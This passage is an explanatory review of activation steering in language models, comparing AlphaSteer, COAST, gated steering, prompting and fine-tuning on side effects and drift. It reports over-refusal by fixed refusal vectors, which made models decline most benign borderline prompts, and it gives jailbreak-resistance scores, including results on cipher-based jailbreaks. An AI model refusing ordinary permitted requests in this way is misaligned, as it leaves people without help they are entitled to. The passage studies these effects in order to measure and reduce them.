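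In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 32 benign training prompts span at most 32 dimensions, which leaves a huge null space but little protection for a new prompt. Many thousands of varied prompts may span the whole space and leave no null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, which makes the push on benign training prompts small rather than zero.

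AlphaSteer worked well on the benchmarks tested. Each cell below gives the percentages for the unsteered model, the fixed refusal vector and AlphaSteer.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 92 / 4 / 91 | 97 / 72 / 96 | 82 / 6 / 79 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50 / 10 / 48 | 50 / 5 / 48 | 50 / 4 / 49 |
| GSM8K problems solved | 81 / 65 / 84 | 96 / 1 / 95 | 79 / 0 / 79 |
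| Jailbreaks resisted | 48 / 100 / 92 | 21 / 100 / 97 | 25 / 99 / 98 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the fixed vector's protection against jailbreaks and avoided nearly all of its side effects. The hardest of these tests for AlphaSteer was the set of borderline prompts in XSTest, where the share of prompts answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. When the team increased the steering strength, the activations of benign prompts hardly moved, while those of malicious prompts shifted in a common direction.

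The fixed vector's results on Qwen show why over-refusal alone is a poor measure of drift. The model still answered 72% of the borderline prompts in XSTest but solved only 1% of the maths problems.

AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where it resisted 63% of jailbreaks that hide a request in a cipher, compared with 100% for the fixed vector. A cipher probably makes a harmful request look unlike the harmful training prompts, so the score stays low. The win rates near 50% are also averages against the unsteered model, so they don't rule out changes in style that made answers neither better nor worse.

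### Choosing the least disruptive push

Some methods accept that the vector will act on every prompt and try to limit what else it changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the idea that a model represents other features as directions too. If steering moves an activation from h to x, its alignment with some other feature f changes by f · (x − h). They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all other features:

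J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ represents which directions are harmful to disturb. Ideally it would be the average of ffᵀ over all of a model's features, but nobody has a complete list of them. The team therefore uses the average of hhᵀ over activations on general text, so a direction counts as harmful to disturb if those activations vary strongly along it.

COAST rescales activations to length 1 and looks for the x that causes the least collateral damage while reaching a required cosine similarity with the steering direction d. If Σ weights all directions equally, the best solution is to rotate h straight towards d, a method called Slerp. Otherwise, an x off that direct path can cause less damage.

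Suppose d is the first of three coordinates and stands for cooking, while the third stands for a recipe-like format. Let the original activation be (0, 1, 0) and the required similarity 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If cooking and recipe format often occur together, so that Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 in the entries that pair the first and third coordinates, the collateral damage from slerp is 0.40. The best solution is about (0.6, 0.77, −0.23), with a damage of 0.33. It pushes slightly against the recipe format to offset what steering towards cooking would do to features that combine the two.

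In Qwen2.5 14B, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks, across plain vector addition and COAST at different strengths. But stronger steering raises collateral damage and lowers accuracy whatever Σ is, so any measure of the push's size might correlate well with accuracy. A better test of Σ would compare pushes of equal length in different directions.

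Comparing COAST with Slerp suggests that Σ adds little. Averaged over steering strengths, their accuracies differed by at most a third of a percentage point in any of the four models, and COAST's was higher in two. COAST's steering success was higher in three models, by at most 2 points. At the same steering success, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than plain addition. Most of that advantage probably comes from keeping the activation's length unchanged, which Slerp also does.

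None of this makes steering depend on whether the concept is relevant. If the required similarity is the same for every prompt, an activation from an answer about closets has to be rotated further than one that already points partly towards cooking. Collateral damage also measures only changes to features other than the target, so it gives no reason to keep the target concept out of an answer about closets.

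Angular Steering, an earlier method that Nguyen and colleagues used as a baseline, rotates the activation within a fixed two-dimensional plane and leaves its other components unchanged. In their tests it preserved accuracy but often steered weakly, with a success rate below 10% on Gemma 2 9B. Its adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point partly towards the target feature, so it acts as a gate with a threshold of zero. If activations on unrelated prompts are spread evenly around zero along that feature, half of them will still be rotated, and the adaptive variant should therefore reduce drift less than a trained gate does.

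### Training the model to tolerate steering

An older approach, KL-then-steer (2024), changes the model instead of the vector. It first trains the model on benign prompts with the steering vector active, minimising the KL divergence between the steered model's output and that of the original, unsteered model. The operator then steers the trained model when a prompt looks dangerous.

This approach reduces the harm from each false alarm but doesn't make false alarms less frequent. If a gate wrongly steers 200 of 10,000 benign prompts, the trained model should answer most of the 200 nearly as it would have without steering. The training has the same weakness as AlphaSteer's null space, because the model can learn to tolerate steering only on the kinds of benign prompts the training includes. Because the training changes the model's weights, a new vector may need another round of it.

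### When the gate does the work

A gate can make a poor vector look precise. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows this with simple logic problems in which a model has to say whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. Llama 3.2 1B always answered "entailment". It was right almost every time on problems such as "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice", and wrong every time on problems such as "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

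The steering vector was built from the difference between activations on successes and failures, and was added at a late layer. Steering only the problem types that the model had been getting wrong raised accuracy on those types to 100%, with no side effects on the others. The same held for models from three other families. Steering appeared to have repaired the models' ability to spot contradictions.

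The transfer test removed the gate and applied Llama's vector to the problems the model had been solving. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the new errors included 298 false claims of a contradiction. The vector had mostly promoted the word "contradiction". In the training data, success on the difficult problems nearly always coincided with that label, so a difference of means could not separate reasoning from wording. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis instead gave a similar drop, to 44.2%. On three other reasoning benchmarks, raising the label's logit had the same effect as the vector.

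The gate in this experiment used the true problem type to select which problems to steer. Each type has only one correct answer, so a program given the type could have printed "contradiction" for those problems without using the model.

The evidence for damage comes mainly from one small model, Llama. It did well on entailment problems only because it always answered "entailment", so it had little reasoning ability to lose on either kind of problem. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the model's own steering vector raised accuracy on the entailment problems from 45.2% to 74.2%.

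The test is still useful for measuring drift because its prompts revealed a fault that a trivia quiz would have missed. "Contradiction" is not a plausible answer to a trivia question. Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing on tasks that the model already performs well and that have the same possible answers as the target. For a cooking vector, the test would include questions about gardening or chemistry, where words such as "oil" and "heat" are plausible but cooking advice is wrong.

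If a classifier can reliably pick out harmful prompts, the operator can send a fixed refusal message instead of steering. In that case, the main advantage of CAST and AlphaSteer is convenience, because they reuse activations the model already computes. Their mistakes on benign prompts are classification errors, which can be reduced with standard remedies such as more varied training data and a threshold suited to the traffic.

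Steering contributes more when recognising the situation is easier than producing the right answer. For example, a probe can detect that a sentence is turning toxic, but it can't write a polite continuation. An operator can check how much the vector contributes by keeping the gate and replacing the steered answer with a stock reply. The vector is unnecessary if the stock reply serves users equally well.

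Every answer has a tone and a length, so a gate for steering either one has no obvious boundary to learn. The operator first has to decide which requests should get a brief or cheerful answer. If all of them should, a gate can't remove the side effects on other behaviours, because those occur on the same prompts as the intended change.

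## Do prompting and fine-tuning drift less than steering?

An operator who wants a model to bring up home cooking can write an instruction or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples) instead of steering it. Both methods can take the question into account, which a fixed vector can't. If the instruction is "Suggest home cooking where it is relevant", the model reads it together with a question about closets and can treat home cooking as irrelevant.

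An instruction influences later tokens through attention. Its effect on each token depends on how closely that token's activation matches the instruction's keys, so its influence can vary along the answer. A steering vector added at every position acts regardless of which tokens the model attends to.

Fine-tuning can make a change depend on the input through the weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common form, training adds a small correction BA to a weight matrix W, so that an activation h produces

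Wh + BAh

The correction depends on h, as AlphaSteer's push does, so it can be large in an answer about supper and close to zero in one about closets. But the model learns that difference only if the training examples contain it. If every example mentions cooking, including the ones about closets, the model learns to mention cooking everywhere.

### What an instruction does to the activations

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the push that an instruction gives. They let a model write an answer with the instruction in its prompt, then ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction. At answer token i, the push is

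Δ_i = h_i with the instruction − h_i without it

Instructing Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic produced a Δ that was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. Other traits and models gave similar results. A fixed vector reproduced this pattern poorly. At the layer where it was added, it left the activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. In later layers the steered activations moved closer to the prompted ones, which partly corrected the mismatch.

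They then trained a replacement that sets its own strength at each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned. On 12 types of formatting instruction in four models, a single-layer version produced the right format in 55% to 66% of cases, compared with 11% to 19% for a fixed vector trained in the same way. A format often depends on only a few points in the text, which may be why applying the same vector throughout does so little. However, α was 1 for both methods, so a stronger fixed vector might have done better.

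These measurements support the idea that an instruction affects some parts of an answer more than others. They don't show that the instruction has no effect on prompts where it doesn't apply, because the answers all came from questions where the model was supposed to follow it.

### A prompt that demands the Eiffel Tower

The Eiffel Tower experiment also tested unsteered Llama 3.1 8B with a system prompt to refer to the tower in every response. The steered and prompted models answered general instructions under the same test conditions.

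| Rating out of 2 | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Harmonic mean of concept, instruction and fluency | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The prompted model also scored higher on concept presence and on following the instruction. An answer's harmonic mean can't exceed 2, so at least 83% of the prompted answers scored above zero on all three measures, compared with at most 44% of the steered ones.

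Prompting therefore inserted an irrelevant topic with much less damage to the rest of the answer, but it also inserted the topic more often, which means more concept bleed on these instructions. Because the prompt told the model to mention the tower even where it was irrelevant, the result doesn't show how often the tower would appear if the operator asked for it only where relevant.

### AxBench and the order to insert the concept

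*AxBench* made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, with 72 training examples that contained each concept and 72 that didn't. It tested every method on ten AlpacaEval instructions per concept, using half to choose the steering strength and half for the final score. GPT-4o mini rated the answers.

For the prompting baseline, a language model was instructed to write a prompt for each concept that would make the answers refer to it even where this seemed out of context. For the fine-tuning baselines, the team trained models only on examples that contained the concept, discarding the rest. Neither approach therefore included anything to keep the concept out of answers to unrelated questions.

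The table gives overall scores out of 2 for the concepts drawn from layer 20 of each model. The last two rows are later results from Heyman and Vandeputte.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.71 | Not tested |
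| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit to the activations | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fixed vectors at all layers, trained to imitate prompting | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| The same with a separate strength for each token | 0.87 | 1.12 |

Difference-of-means vectors scored far below prompting and fine-tuning. Most of that gap can't be explained by their being applied regardless of the prompt, because fixed vectors at all layers are too, and they scored about as well as prompting. The fixed vectors were better trained and act on more layers.

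Heyman and Vandeputte broke the ratings down and found that their best method beat prompting by including the concept more successfully. On the smaller model, however, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction than those from prompting, so a method can score higher overall than prompting and still drift more.

### How far better vectors close the gap

SAE features scored poorly partly because the wrong ones were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* kept only features with a high output score, which measures how directly a feature affects the model's output, and nearly tripled the SAE scores on Gemma 2 9B. Among methods that edit activations, the selected features scored highest at layer 31 and reached 91% of the best score at layer 20.

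*Steering LLMs?* labelled features by matching them to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned each feature's strength separately. On tags from several of the site's forums, steering scored about as well as the LoRA baseline but below prompting. Steering and prompting had similar concept ratings, so most of the gap in overall score probably came from relevance and fluency. This inference is uncertain because the best strength for the concept rating may not be the best for the overall score. The paper describes feature steering as "controlled damage" and considers it less useful in production than in research.

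*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing methods at equal effect. For each of 500 *AxBench* concepts, it trained a LoRA and a shift adapter on Gemma 2 2B. The shift adapter learns a shift to add to the activations.

| Rating out of 2 | Shift adapter compared with LoRA |
|---|---|
| Concept | 0.965 against 0.983 |
| Relevance to the instruction | 0.09 lower |
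| Fluency | 0.02 lower |

The shift adapter lost more relevance than fine-tuning did, with almost the same amount of the concept in the answers. The difference equals one full rating point in about one of every eleven answers. This suggests that fine-tuning preserves more of the original answer, but only slightly more when the shift is well trained. Both methods still inserted the concept into answers where it didn't belong.

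### Style instructions have side effects too

An instruction to be concise applies to every question, so there is no reason to expect the model to ignore it. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested what else such instructions change. They surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and picked 12 common style words, such as "friendly", "expert" and "efficient". They then took 200 conversations, half of them requests for help with tasks and half everyday talk. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B answered the opening message of each conversation with and without a request for each style.

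Another copy of Qwen3-8B compared each answer written with a style instruction to a neutral one and chose the one that showed a given trait more strongly. A win rate of 50% means no change. Answers written with the instruction to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. The instruction to be efficient lowered the win rate on helpfulness to 33.8%.

Many of the changes followed answer length, as they do in steering. Answers were longer in 20.9% of comparisons when the model was told to be efficient, and in 74.6% when it was told to be engaging. The side effects could also be asymmetric: the instruction to be impartial made answers less empathetic (they won 40.1% of comparisons on empathy), while the instruction to be empathetic made them more impartial (57.6% on impartiality). Prompting therefore causes this kind of drift too, though some of the measured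 drift may come from the judge, since a longer answer gives more evidence of expertise.

Cho and colleagues then chose five strong side effects and tried to restore the trait that each had weakened. They either named both traits in the instruction or kept the original instruction and added a difference-of-means vector for the weakened trait. Each cell gives the win rates in per cent for the original instruction alone, the instruction naming both traits, and the original instruction plus the vector, in that order.

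| Requested trait / missing trait | Requested trait | Missing trait |
|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81.2 / 48.2 / 36.7 | 28.1 / 70.9 / 66.0 |
| Efficient / helpful | 53.2 / 39.4 / 31.5 | 29.1 / 94.5 / 94.1 |
| Curious / empathetic | 82.2 / 93.4 / 94.0 | 43.8 / 87.8 / 82.0 |
| Engaging / impartial | 98.2 / 99.0 / 94.8 | 30.4 / 48.4 / 47.4 |
| Polite / efficient | 69.7 / 98.3 / 95.9 | 44.0 / 64.1 / 45.9 |

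In the second and fourth rows, the vector and the longer instruction restored the missing trait to within one percentage point of each other, so their effects on the requested trait can be compared directly. The requested trait ended up 8 points lower with the vector than with the longer instruction in one row, and 4 points lower in the other.

This is some of the most direct evidence that steering disturbs more than prompting, but it covers only two pairs of traits, each tested in a single model with 8 billion parameters. The team also chose the steering layer by how well it restored the missing trait, which favours a strong effect over preserving the requested trait. A different layer or a weaker vector might have disturbed the requested trait less.

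### Opinions that spread from one issue to another

Anthropic's study of political features found a less clear difference. Durmus et al. wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, each giving Claude 3 Sonnet a position to express, and measured its multiple-choice answers on both issues. For example, when told to generally oppose abortion, the model gave 83.0% anti-abortion answers and 51.5% anti-immigration answers. When told to generally favour abortion rights, it gave 12.8% and 16.3%.

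The next table compares the shifts between opposing prompts with the shifts when Anthropic increased the anti-abortion feature's strength from −5 to 5. It treats the reported changes for the feature as percentage points.

| Change | Shift on the intended issue | Shift on the other issue |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion prompts, generally for to generally against | 70 | 35 |
| Abortion prompts, strongly for to strongly against | 55 | 8 |
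| Immigration prompts, generally for to cautious | 48 | 22 |
| Immigration prompts, strongly for to strongly against | 49 | 12 |
| Anti-abortion feature, −5 to 5 | 50 | 22 |

For an intended shift of about 50 points, the prompts moved the other issue by 8 to 22 points, and steering the feature moved it by 22. Prompting's side effect was therefore no larger than steering's in these cases, and sometimes smaller, but it depended heavily on the wording. The small shift in the second row is also misleading, because even the prompt that strongly supported abortion rights gave 40.9% anti-immigration answers, far more than the milder version did.

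A prompt that assigns one political opinion may lead the model to infer what else such a person believes. This mechanism would differ from that of a vector containing two correlated concepts, though a user would see much the same result. Durmus et al. don't list a score without a political prompt beside these results, but their charts of feature steering include the unsteered model, at strength 0, as a baseline for how far each prompt moved the model. They conclude that neither prompting nor feature steering is clearly superior.

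### The comparison that would settle it

Another test by Heyman and Vandeputte, on the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination, comes close to the right design. For each steering method, they searched for the coefficient at which steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones, then compared the strength of the trait. On a scale of 0 to 100, difference-of-means steering scored 29 to 35 across three models, prompting scored 72 to 96, and their fixed vectors at all layers scored 84 to 96. Matching coherence removes the objection that one method was just applied more strongly. But the questions were generated to test each trait, and coherence doesn't measure whether a trait appears where it shouldn't.

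A direct test of drift would match the methods on prompts where the concept belongs and compare them where it doesn't:

1. Write related and unrelated prompts for each concept, and sample several answers to each from the unchanged model.
2. Vary the strength of every method. For steering this is the coefficient, for LoRA a factor on the correction BA, and for prompting a series of wordings from mild to insistent.
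3. Using some of the related prompts, choose settings that produce the same amount of the concept, for instance a mention of cooking in 70% of answers. Check the match on the remaining related prompts.
4. On the unrelated prompts, count mentions of the concept as faults, and record changes in relevance, length, tone and refusals from the unchanged model.

The test should include two versions of each baseline. One prompt would tell the model to mention cooking only when relevant, and the other would tell it to always mention cooking. One model would be fine-tuned only on answers that mention cooking, and the other would also be trained on ordinary answers to unrelated questions. Steering would need to be tested both with and without a gate that controls when the vector is applied, since conditional steering is the fairer comparison for a prompt that contains a condition.

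If drift depends mainly on whether a method is conditional, the selective prompt, the model trained on both kinds of example and the gated vector should all drift much less than their unconditional versions. If fixed vectors still drift more than the prompt that always asks for cooking, the way steering changes the activations must cause the extra drift.
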